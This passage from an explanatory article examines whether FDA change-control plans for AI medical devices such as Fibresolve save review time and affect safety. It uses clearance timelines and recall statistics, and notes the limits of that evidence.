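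Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also argue that a plan can bring improvements to patients years sooner. The plan probably saved less time on this first update. According to the FDA's database, the agency received the application for the plan on June 30, 2025 and cleared it 130 days later. The median for the ordinary route in 2024 was 151 days, so applying directly for approval of version 2 might have taken about as long. A plan saves more time if the company uses it again for later updates.

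Public records don't show whether hospitals are using version 2 yet. AccessGUDID (2026), the US register of medical devices, listed Fibresolve as version 1.0 in April, three months before the paper came out.

### What recalls can reveal

Recall figures do not yet show whether plans make devices safer. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation.

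These figures don't separate devices with plans from the rest, and there are too few devices with plans for a useful comparison. Dabek and colleagues found 43. If those were recalled at the same rate, about three would be affected. Even if plans doubled the risk, the difference could easily be due to chance. Most devices with plans are also new, so there has been less time to discover their faults.

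Recalls, like published incidents, leave out faults that nobody notices. If an update to Fibresolve made it miss the disease more often in one group of patients, their doctors would only see more "inconclusive" results, which are common anyway.
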